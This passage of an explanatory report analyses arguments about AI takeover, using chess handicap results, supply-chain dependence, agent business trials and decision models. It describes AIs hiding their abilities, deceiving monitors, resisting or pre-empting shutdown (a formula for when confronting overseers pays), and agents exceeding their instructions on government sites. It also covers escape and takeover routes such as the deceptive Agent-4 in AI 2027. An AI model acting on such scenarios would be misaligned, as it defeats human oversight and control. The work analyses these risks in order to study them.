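| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 13, 2, 1 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7, 5, 2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39, 11, 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
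| Queen | Jaan Ehlvest | 3 minutes | 3, 0, 1 | Restrepo |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | Lost by 14 points to 20 | Leela Chess Zero |

In titotal's experiment, an amateur rated 1100 easily beat Stockfish when it played without its queen. That player would now be a heavy underdog against Leela at the same odds. In 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project already estimated its engine's strength without a queen at between 2000 and 2700, depending on how long the human had to think. Stockfish was far stronger than any human in an even game, but the new engines do better at these odds because their makers trained and tuned them to exploit human mistakes.

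### Handicaps that are still too large

Having more time to think helps the human players most. Kaufman, aged 78, generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz but generally wins in slower games. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2321, nearly 600 points below its 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero estimates from these results that Leela without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 in a slow game. The world's best players are rated about 300 to 400 points higher and should usually win.

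On a chess forum, a programmer objected that blitz results prove nothing because people make silly errors when they have no time. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but added that a human with a full extra queen usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. The engine can win from such a position only by setting problems until its opponent gets one wrong.

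With a large enough handicap, the chess engine Leela has too few pieces left for its skill to make up for the missing ones. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for fourteen combinations of missing pieces, from two knights to a queen and both rooks. One commenter, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess, beat Leela within about nine attempts when it lacked both bishops and both knights. The commenter argued that a superhuman search is much more powerful when there is a lot to search. With only a queen, two rooks and some pawns, Leela has few ways to create threats, and a careful beginner can check each one.

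The online statistics probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning consistently move on to harder odds, while those who keep losing stay to try again. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to hurry. The matches against named grandmasters avoid this selection effect but not the temptation to hurry, as Ehlvest's explanation shows. Kaufman announced another challenge, at two-knight odds, for March 2026 and expected only a player of Xiong's class to win, but an international master had already beaten that version convincingly in slightly slower practice games.

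### How a takeover differs from chess

An AI that starts without money can earn some, and one without helpers can recruit people who were working for its opponents. In chess, pieces don't change sides, and a player who starts without a rook can get a new one only by moving a pawn all the way across the board. Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces join the captor's army, would be a better model. titotal concedes this kind of point, listing secret information, new technology, betrayal and a far wider choice of strategies as real-world features that favour the more intelligent side.

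The chess comparison also assumes that humans know they are in a contest with the AI. titotal's scenario is a war in which humans discover a rogue AI early, while they still have overwhelming resources. A commenter replied that the AI would be unlikely to reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting its deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. If the AI can hide until it is strong, humans never get to use their early advantage in resources, the equivalent of the extra queen.

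Other differences favour the humans. Their advantage may be much larger than an extra queen, since titotal imagines all the world's armed forces combined against an AI that still depends on people for its electricity. An AI that owns nothing may be closer to a lone king than to a side without a rook. The rules of chess are also complete and fixed, so an engine can simulate any line of play exactly, while an AI planning a takeover would have to guess how governments, markets and frightened people would react.

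The AI would also have little chance to practise. Leela's networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games in which losing had no consequences, while a failed takeover could get an AI shut down and make people more alert to the next attempt. The AI might also have to get through several stages in a row: escaping, raising money, securing hardware and surviving discovery. Leela without a rook won 39 of its 59 blitz games against top grandmasters, or 66%. If each stage were as difficult as one of those games, and the stages were independent, the chance of getting through all four would be 0.66⁴, or about 19%.

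Chess organisers also forbid the human side from using computers. Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone who seemed to have used an engine, since a competent player with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would be very hard to beat. Humans facing a rogue AI would be under no such rule, and titotal raises the possibility that they could defeat a much more intelligent AI by working with a less intelligent but more controllable one. That would depend on the weaker AI being trustworthy, but the chess results suggest that even a modest improvement in human accuracy would matter a great deal.

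Speed could favor either side. Leela's advantage is greatest when humans must decide within seconds, and an AI would think far faster than any government. But an AI that has to earn money, wait for deliveries and rely on hired people can't act as fast as it thinks. Its opponents would then have weeks or months to respond to each move, if they knew the AI was working against them.

### Dependence on the people it defeats

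*AGI Ruin* describes a scene in which everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objected that humans could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it, because an AI that killed everyone might cut off its own power supply. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. The processors on which AI runs last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Its main steps depend on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is known only to engineers who learned it on the job.

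AI Impacts considers several replies. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be sure its methods worked without trying them, and practising chip manufacture would be much easier to notice than lying about its aims. It might persuade the people it needs to work for it, but there are a great many of them, spread across countries with different loyalties. Or it might not care whether it survived, but then it would probably have no long-term goals, and therefore much less reason to seize power.

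The objection is convincing against an AI that kills people before planning how to manage without them. It is much weaker against a takeover that spares people, because the AI could keep paying the engineers to do their jobs. In both of the longer plots, the AI plans ahead. In *AGI Ruin* it has its own microscopic factories before it kills anyone, and Sable lets the survivors of its pandemic keep working until robots can replace them.

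A commenter complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed some obvious ways to make it easier. Manufacturers designed today's supply chains to produce advanced chips cheaply in huge numbers, but an AI that needed only a few could accept slower, simpler methods. If it needed only a small share of the world's existing processors, the rest could serve as spares for years. It might not have to hide its preparations, because companies would gladly buy, and help improve, robots that could run a data centre or a factory.

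These answers make independence look achievable but slow. An AI that waits for robots has to hide its intentions, or keep enough people on its side, until they are built. Meanwhile, other developers would be training their own models, some of which might compete with it or expose it. The need for infrastructure therefore raises the level of capability that premise 1 requires, since the AI must be able to sustain a long deception as well as plan a clever escape, but it doesn't make the premise false.

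### Whether the plot needs nanotechnology

In *AGI Ruin*, molecular machinery removes this delay. If an AI could get a self-copying factory from a few laboratory orders, it would have an industry small enough to hide, quick to grow and independent of human labour. It might also get better hardware to think with. No ordinary technology does all of these things, which is why critics have so often questioned whether this step is feasible.

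The blogger who played Stockfish also published an essay in 2023 on "diamondoid bacteria", the tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material that Yudkowsky often uses as his example. The blogger reviewed the research on building such structures atom by atom and found a small field that had largely stalled, where experimenters were still struggling with the most basic operations. Theoretical designs existed for parts of the machinery, but nobody was close to making a working device. The blogger accepted that an AI might speed up the work, but argued that calculation could not replace the laboratory, because simulations of matter at that scale rely on approximations that researchers have to check against experiments.

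If that is right, the AI needs laboratories, time and many failed attempts, and one unsuspecting helper with a beaker will not be enough. Defenders of the story reply that nanotechnology was meant as a lower bound, one sufficient route among many. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, so some form of the technology is possible. Sable also gets most of the way to power without nanotechnology.

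The reply is logically sound, but dropping the nanotechnology weakens the case. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gave the AI a 20% chance of succeeding through molecular machinery and a further 10% chance of succeeding through slower methods if that failed, for a total of 30%. If the critique persuaded them that the machinery could not work in time, their estimate would fall to between 10% and 30%, depending on how often slower methods would have worked in the cases they had assigned to nanotechnology. The existence of other routes would not be enough to justify keeping the original 30%. Those routes also take longer and involve more people, which makes the AI more likely to be discovered.

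### Agents with a few hundred dollars

Developers now let AI agents run small businesses, so some of the early steps in these plots are no longer hypothetical. In February 2025, Andon Labs, which tests such agents, released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first models tested, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But all the models were erratic, and some runs collapsed after the agent misread a delivery date.

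A later version covers a full simulated year and again starts with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average of about $8,000, well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs had estimated a good strategy would earn. More capable models have appeared since then, so the record may now be higher.

Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. In spring 2025, in a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money over about a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Newer models did much better in a second phase later that year and had few loss-making weeks, but staff could still talk them into bad deals.

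These agents had more than the AI in a minimal-asset story, since people supplied their hardware, opened their accounts and stocked the shelves. They also didn't need to hide. But nobody had trained them to gain power. Turning a small stake into a larger one is also the first thing an AI with nothing would have to do. Researchers have also studied whether AI programs can spread between computers on their own, which bears on how an escaped copy might find hardware.

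Being able to earn a living is far from enough to take over the world. Millions of people could support themselves as remote workers starting with only a laptop, and premise 1 is false of every one of them. An AI with the abilities of one capable person would therefore not satisfy the premise for any p high enough to worry about, even if it never slept. An AI that matched a large organisation of experts and could run many copies of itself at high speed might well earn money, hire people and stay hidden for a time. But it would still face opponents who held nearly all the resources and had their own AI systems to consult.

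Premise 1 becomes plausible for an AI that is well ahead of any such organisation, anticipates human error at least as well as Leela anticipates weak players' mistakes, and can build a replacement for human industry before people realise what it is for. The handicap games are good evidence that a lead in skill can overcome disadvantages that experienced players once thought decisive. But the side giving the handicap still had most of its pieces in all of these games, and no experiment so far indicates how large a lead an AI would need if it started with no resources.

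## The second premise: more resources never hurt

Even if some very capable AI could win from nothing, the a fortiori argument still depends on monotonicity, the assumption that adding resources never lowers the AI's chance of success if everything else stays fixed. The argument for this assumption is good, but it relies heavily on that condition, and in practice people seldom give an AI a resource without changing something else.

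### The argument from unused resources

Suppose an AI has no money, and its best plan starts with freelance work and would succeed 2% of the time. With ten million dollars, the same AI could leave the money in the bank and follow the old plan with the same chance of success, or follow a better plan if the money made one possible. Its best plan with the money is therefore at least as good as its best plan without it. This argument assumes that an owner can leave unwanted goods unused at no cost, which economists call free disposal.

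Let Π(r) be the set of plans an AI can carry out with resources r. If a larger bundle r′ contains everything in r, then Π(r′) contains every plan in Π(r), so the best plan in the larger set can't be worse than the best plan in the smaller one.

The premise holds only if the AI chooses well. People who inherit a fortune sometimes lose it in a venture they could not otherwise have afforded, and an AI with a large budget might likewise try something bold and fail where a poorer one would have been patient. The AIs in minimal-asset stories are probably too clever for this to matter much, but it could matter for weaker systems.

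The premise also requires that having a resource and not using it be no different for the AI from not having it. Chess doesn't meet this condition. Players can't take their own pieces off the board, and they sometimes lose only because those pieces block their king's escape. Resources that people supply can also hinder an AI, mostly because of what comes with them.

### Access that comes with monitoring

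A company that gives an AI agent a budget and a login usually also records what the agent does with them, and this monitoring could leave the AI less likely to succeed than if it had no resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI on its own goes unnoticed 90% of the time and then wins 2% of the time, for an overall chance of 1.8%. Inside a company, the same AI would win half the time if it went unnoticed, so it would be better off there only if it avoided detection in more than 3.6% of attempts. If the company's monitoring caught 99 attempts in 100, the AI's chance would be 0.5%, less than a third of its chance on its own.

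Leaving the budget unspent would not help the AI, since the company monitors it either way. But the example doesn't refute monotonicity, because it changes both the budget and the monitoring. If only the budget grows, the AI does no worse. The example shows only that "everything else fixed" fails when access comes with supervision.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls measures of this kind option control, because they shape what an AI can do, and distinguishes them from motivation control, which shapes its goals. He expects earlier and weaker AIs to carry out much of the option control, including monitoring their successors.

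That makes the strength of the monitoring depend on the monitors' own loyalty. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants, which share human aims, leave some resources to people, while misaligned variants keep everything. Suppose that aligned variants leave people 20%, and that monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 80% of the resources of those they catch. A misaligned variant's expected loss is then 40%, which is more than the 20% it gains by not sharing, so misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads. Once half the population is misaligned, the expected loss falls to 20%, and beyond that point the misaligned variants take over. An AI could therefore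 keep its access while the supervision that came with it weakened.

### Rivals and defenders with AI of their own

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that dominance depends on an agent's advantage over other agents. Many prediction problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a large increase in computing power gives only a little more foresight. A slight lead in speed or prediction is therefore not enough, and an AI would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other agent to be sure that none could outwit it. The industry that builds computers for one AI also builds them for others. If an AI's computing power grows tenfold while everyone else's grows a hundredfold, its position gets worse even though it has more resources.

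Monotonicity holds here too, since the tenfold increase would have helped if the rivals had stayed the same. It would be a mistake to measure resources in dollars or processors and then compare AIs from different years as though the world around them were the same. Takahashi also describes how a small lead could become permanent, if an agent that gets ahead by luck uses its lead to secure technology or resources before the others catch up.

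Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the first superintelligent AI, meaning one vastly better than humans in every domain. He argues that by the time it exists, somewhat weaker AIs will have changed the world it has to take over. Some of them will have worked to improve security at the company that built it, and competing companies may have systems nearly as good. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast.

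The AIs that people rely on for defence could also turn against them. A monitor might approve behaviour it was supposed to report, or a model asked to help stop another company's model might go rogue for its own reasons. Because a group of AIs can carry out a takeover, strong rivals may reduce any single AI's chance of winning more than they reduce the chance that humans lose control. Carlsmith adds that a takeover by a group needs more explanation, because several AIs have to be misaligned and, if they work together, each has to prefer a share of the winnings to a deal with humans.

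### Supplies that people can cut off

A well-supplied AI depends on others to keep providing much of what it has. Its owner pays for electricity and server time by the month and can stop paying. If an agent controls an account holding ten million dollars but the bank can freeze it within an hour, the agent has only what it can move in that hour to use in a takeover. So r should measure what the AI would keep after its suppliers realised it had turned on them.

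Counted this way, dependence reduces the benefit of resources, perhaps to nothing, but doesn't make them harmful. An AI that lost all its supplies would be back at the minimal start. Dependence is therefore not a counterexample to monotonicity, though it can make an AI look much richer than it is.

Mohseni's paper also models the bargaining power people have over an AI that depends on them but cares nothing for them. Their leverage is the share of the AI's output that would disappear without their cooperation, plus the cost they could impose on it in a conflict as a fraction of what it could produce. People can remain as well off as they were before AI only if this sum exceeds the share of resources they need for that. For example, if people needed 20% of all resources and could impose a cost of 5%, they would be worse off than before once the AI could produce 85% of its full output without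 them. Mohseni assumes that both parts of the sum shrink as AI becomes more capable.

Leverage also helps only if somebody can use it. Mohseni finds that if an AI can buy the same input from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. So an AI could depend completely on humanity even though no single company or country could restrain it. It could also gain power before it became independent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could covertly influence world leaders, pay people and companies to complete tasks, or hack critical infrastructure.

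### Resources that alarm people

We can easily imagine the same budget without the monitoring, or the same computers without the rivals, but a resource is harder to separate from the alarm it causes. A government that learns that an AI controls an enormous data centre may strengthen its defences for that reason, and it won't relax just because half the processors are idle. Free disposal fails here, because acquiring the resource lowers the AI's chances whether or not the AI uses it.

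Research on war gives a reason to expect such reactions. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from a model in which both sides would do better to bargain than to fight, since fighting destroys some of what they want. Bargaining can still fail when one side is growing stronger, because that side can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. The weakening side may then prefer to fight early. Mohseni models a version of this problem in which people can halt an AI's development before it becomes independent of them, and they do so when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger one would have little to fear from a conflict.

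Of all the exceptions, this one comes closest to refuting the premise. A defender of monotonicity can hold people's alarm fixed, but that means comparing the real world with one where people ignore something that would actually frighten them. The exception applies only when people notice the resources and have the time and means to respond. Mohseni also shows that, under certain conditions, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI, even an aligned one, gains by hiding its abilities. A data centre is harder to hide than an ability, but an AI spread across thousands of ordinary customer accounts might control a great deal without alarming anybody.

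### Being able to win and wanting to try

Resources can also affect whether an AI attempts a takeover at all. Carlsmith argues that writers on AI risk often skip this question. They show that power would be useful to an AI and conclude that it would seize power, without considering what else it could do.

His framework compares the AI's best "rogue" option, which here means its best plan for takeover, with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Four attitudes decide between them:

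- satisfaction, or how good the non-rogue option is by the AI's standards;
- ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way;
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to leave her old life behind and live under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught. A promotion that doubled her salary might give her less reason to steal, even if it also gave her better access to the payment system.

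An AI could be in the same position. Suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has no inhibitions. It tries if its chance of success multiplied by 100 exceeds the value of carrying on as it is. (Carlsmith doesn't assume that AIs calculate this strictly, and the numbers are invented.)

| AI | Chance of success | Value of trying | Value of carrying on | Does it try? | Chance of takeover |
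|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with nothing | 2% | 2 | 1 | Yes | 2% |
| Well supplied and well treated | 50% | 50 | 60 | No | 0% |
| Almost certain to win | 99% | 99 | 80 | Yes | 99% |

The chance of success rises from row to row, as monotonicity requires, but the chance of takeover falls to zero before it rises again. The AI with nothing attempts a takeover despite poor odds because it has little to lose. The well-supplied AI doesn't attempt one, although it would be 25 times as likely to succeed.

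Some writers hope to keep AIs in the middle row. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs legal ownership of their own weights and the computing power they need to exist, so that a violent takeover would become "an inefficient strategy". It also raises the worry that an AI might use its new security to prepare a takeover in secret, and answers that the other AIs and the humans would share an interest in stopping it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that people who expect an AI to take whatever they make will produce very little, so a patient AI may get more by leaving them enough to stay productive. The AI has this incentive only while it wants things that people make.

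### How resources can raise the incentive

The last row of the table contains one reply to these hopes. As success becomes nearly certain, the AI no longer has to worry about failure. Carlsmith adds that an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions don't block. It then needs only to slightly prefer the world after a takeover to its best alternative. He thinks the classic argument for AI risk works well for AIs in this position but is much less clear for weaker ones. Enough additional resources could move an AI from the middle row to the last.

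A comfortable AI also has more to lose if people switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward v in each period and has a probability s of being shut down in each period. By paying a one-off cost C, it can confront its overseers and end the threat for good. Its incentive to do so is

Δ = γv / (1 − γ) − C − v / (1 − γ(1 − s)),

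where γ measures how much the AI values a reward one period later. The first term is the value of an uninterrupted future after the confrontation, and the last is the value of cooperating until somebody shuts it down. The AI confronts its overseers if Δ is positive.

For a far-sighted AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, the formula reduces to about 48.75v − C. If C is 60, an AI earning 1 per period has an incentive of −11.25 and cooperates, but an AI earning 2 has an incentive of +37.5 and attacks. More resources can therefore turn a cooperative AI hostile if they double its reward without raising C, the cost of confrontation.

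The result depends on the AI being far-sighted and at risk of shutdown. If people never shut it down, s is zero and Δ equals −v − C, which is negative however much the AI earns. This supports the proposal in *Against Coercion*, provided the AI believes the guarantee. An AI with γ = 0.5 also has no reason to attack in the example, because it cares too little about the future. Saklakov assumes confrontation always succeeds, so the model leaves out failure aversion and probably overstates the incentive for an AI that might lose.

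Fear can also make conflict more likely. In the same example, if nervous people raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 5% per period, the incentive to fight for the AI earning 1 rises from −11.25 to about +22. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by fighting and both sides know it, because either the AI attacks or people who see the danger shut it down first.

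The hope of satisfying an AI also assumes that it can have enough. An AI with an open-ended goal, such as producing as much of something as possible, can always use more resources. For such an AI, carrying on as before might never be worth nearly as much as controlling everything. Mohseni treats insatiable goals as an assumption that could be false. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that deals between humans tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that this balance might not exist with a sufficiently intelligent AI.

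More resources can therefore raise or lower an AI's incentive to attempt a takeover, and the formula for success can't determine which effect is larger. Resources are most likely to discourage an attempt when the AI's goals are modest, its position is secure and its chance of winning is far from certain.

### The compared AIs are not equally capable

Monotonicity holds capability fixed, but the first dangerous AI with ample resources will probably be less capable than the first with none. Let c\*(r) be the minimum capability an AI with resources r needs to be dangerous. If resources help, c\*(r) falls as r rises.

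Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI with nothing becomes dangerous at a capability of 10, and an AI with ample resources at 6. The best AIs are at 4 today and gain 1 point each year. They would then become dangerous in two years if they had ample resources, and in six years if they had nothing.

The minimal-asset story is about the AI of year 6. The a fortiori conclusion is that an AI with a capability of 10 and ample resources could also win. That is true in this example, but the danger began four years earlier, so someone who accepted the story and waited for an AI that could win without resources would have missed its start.

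Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a closely related objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which he wrote partly in response to *AGI Ruin*. He thinks it very unlikely that the first disaster will come from an AI that can easily build nanotechnology and overpower everyone. He argues that before such an AI exists, other AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development. He also doubts that a very capable AI could hide its abilities until it was ready, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back.

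If earlier AIs advance human research, the thresholds may move. If better defences raise both thresholds by half a point a year, the well-supplied AI becomes dangerous in year 4, at a capability of 8, and the AI with nothing becomes dangerous only in year 12. If people instead give AIs more resources every year, the well-supplied AI could become dangerous before year 2.

The gap could also be much shorter than four years. If capability rose by 8 points a year and the thresholds stayed at 6 and 10, the well-supplied AI would become dangerous after three months and the AI with no resources after nine months. Christiano guesses that less than a year separates a world in which AI only does research from one in which it controls killer robots everywhere. If he is right, the story would be wrong about the date by only a few months, though it could still be wrong about which AI to watch.

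The first dangerous AI would also behave differently from the one in the story. Having only just reached its threshold, it would have a real chance of either success or failure. Its satisfaction, its inhibitions, its fear of failure and the quality of the monitoring would all affect whether it tried. It would more likely misuse permissions it already had than invent a new technology. Precautions that look hopeless against the AI in the story might work against this one.

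### How much of the premise survives

More resources never hurt a single AI's chances of takeover if it chooses its plans well, can keep the resources after turning on whoever supplied them, and faces the same supervision, rivals and degree of alarm as before. This claim is close to a truism, and it is enough for the deduction. Comparing an escaped copy with a supervised agent inside a company also requires an estimate of whether the agent's access helps it more than the supervision hinders it. The access might outweigh the supervision at a company that never reads its agents' logs, but not at one that reads them carefully.

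## Stories in which the AI starts with resources

Writers who expect people to give AIs money, hardware and permissions can start with an AI that has these resources and ask what it could do with them. They aren't inferring anything from a harder case, so they don't need to assume monotonicity or show that an AI could win from nothing. But they have to explain why people would hand over so much and why they couldn't take it back.

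### Hundreds of millions of workers

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes begins with the hardware a company owns on the day it finishes training the first human-level AI. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the machines that trained it can then run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation such an AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy, able to do anything a person could do working remotely, uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. The training budget would therefore pay for

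10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 317 million years. If training took a year, the same machines could run about 317 million copies at once. If it took four months, they could run three times as many. Karnofsky points out that several hundred million workers would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

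This estimate depends on training taking a very large amount of computation. If a human-level AI took only 10²⁷ operations to train and each copy needed the same computation to run as before, the developer would have enough hardware for about 317,000 copies. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his own, though at a later date. He also expects the initial population to grow, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

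None of these AIs has to be cleverer than a capable person. Even together, though, they could be stopped if people realised what was happening and attacked or shut down the few places that housed most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", where they could safely run servers and factories. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or secretly use a company's servers for something else while appearing to do the company's work. If they already operated military drones, they might be able to defend some territory or make a deal with a government. People might then hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack small countries that could do serious damage in return.

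Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs cooperate against humanity. Some people object that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This reply works only if most of the AIs take part. If one copy in ten joined a conspiracy, there would be 32 million conspirators and 285 million potential informers. Copies of the same model might cooperate more easily than human rebels, since each could predict the others by asking what it would do itself. But supervisors could also take advantage of this similarity. They could invite one copy to join a fake conspiracy thousands of times and learn how the rest would respond, unless the model could tell the test from a real conspiracy.

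### Why companies would hand over decisions

Karnofsky expects companies to deploy AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction), Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain why cautious companies might act like reckless ones. A firm can cut costs, raise productivity or gain market share by letting AI make more of its decisions. A competitor that would rather keep people in charge may have to follow or go out of business.

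Keeping a person involved in decisions also becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI gets faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a decision has 100 steps and an AI needs one second for each. A fully automated firm decides in 100 seconds. A firm that leaves one step to a person who needs ten minutes takes 699 seconds, about seven times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the automated firm needs 10 seconds and the other about 610, or 61 times as long. Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would hold back the whole economy in the same way, and that somebody would eventually exploit the unused opportunity. They think the pressure to hand decisions to AI may be strongest in war, where militaries already use AI to identify targets and steer drones.

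Rules that bind every competitor can relieve this pressure. Large passenger aircraft still have two pilots, although software does much of the flying, because regulators require all airlines to use them. The economic argument is therefore strongest where no authority can impose a common rule, such as between rival armies.

Delegating decisions is also different from losing control of them. Shareholders leave nearly every decision to managers, but they can still dismiss the managers. Growiec and Prettner's definition of "AI takeover" includes people voluntarily giving up their power to decide. If a takeover has to be against people's wishes, it happens only when they want their power back and can't get it. Growiec and Prettner expect the loss to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than human ones. This is plausible if the AIs resist, or if nobody can run the economy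 without them, but neither condition follows from the profit motive alone.

### The handover in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, tells a detailed story of such a handover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also wrote the account of Pizarro's conquest. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up its own research. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. Its researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese competitor is only months behind, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model.

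The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows development, the researchers build safer models, and humans keep control. In the other, the company carries on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. The successor is so useful that officials come to depend on its advice. The government sets up special economic zones in which AIs direct the construction of robots, and American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that mainly benefits the AIs. By 2030 the robot economy can run without people, and the AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

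In *AI 2027*, the AI wins by obtaining factories and political influence from people who have ordinary reasons to provide them, including profit, convenience and fear of a rival. Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the AI gradually receives control of the economy "because it makes economic sense". He helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge of whether its plot is better than the Sable story's.

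The plot depends heavily on how fast events move. Its dates are roughly the timing the authors considered most likely, but their median estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in footnotes to *AI 2027*. With slower progress, the committee would have more time to investigate the warning, and outsiders would have more time to hear about it. The plot also depends on an AI that is misaligned and can hide how badly. The economic argument explains why people would trust Agent-4's successor with so much, but it gives no reason to think the successor would betray them.

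### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control in which no AI has to betray anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs could fill all these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. They could gradually stop serving human interests even if no human or AI intended it.

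States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government that doesn't depend on taxes can more easily ignore its citizens, and many such governments do. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government stops needing its citizens' money, though Norway still needs their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Voters who wanted to stop this might get most of their information from AI systems that those companies run. An individual country or firm that refused to take part would fall behind, for the reasons Growiec and Prettner give.

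An optimist can answer that people would still have votes and property, and that AIs loyal to their users could warn them and help them organise. A pessimist can reply that votes and property rights have lasted partly because governments needed the cooperation of the people who held them. Nobody knows how long these rights would last if that need disappeared. The optimist's case looks stronger if the change takes many decades, and stronger still if AIs serve the people who use them.

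This argument doesn't depend on whether an AI could win a conflict with humanity, because nobody attempts a takeover. It would still hold even if someone proved that AIs would never seek power. But the outcome is harder to recognise, because people agree to each step and there may be no single day on which they lose control.

### The confinement objection in late 2026

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander says the only reasonable response to the old confinement objection is now "lol". He imagines the first superintelligence reading the escape plans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for amusement while it counts the automated factories that investors are competing to build for it.

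Developments since the review appeared in 2025 mostly support him on models in use. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. Models in staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a major change in risk, because it can no longer rely mainly on isolation and depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. In research, the company has also put a team of 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million, but more workers than most companies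 have.

Agents have also used their access in ways nobody asked for. In September 2026 OpenAI was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). This did little harm, but the agents didn't have to escape or steal anything to do it.

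These facts concern access much more than authority. An agent that can read a company's messages and edit its code can do a lot of damage, but it has far less authority than Agent-4's successor, which directs factories and advises governments. So the late-2026 evidence supports the opening of the resource-rich stories better than their later stages.

### Withholding resources

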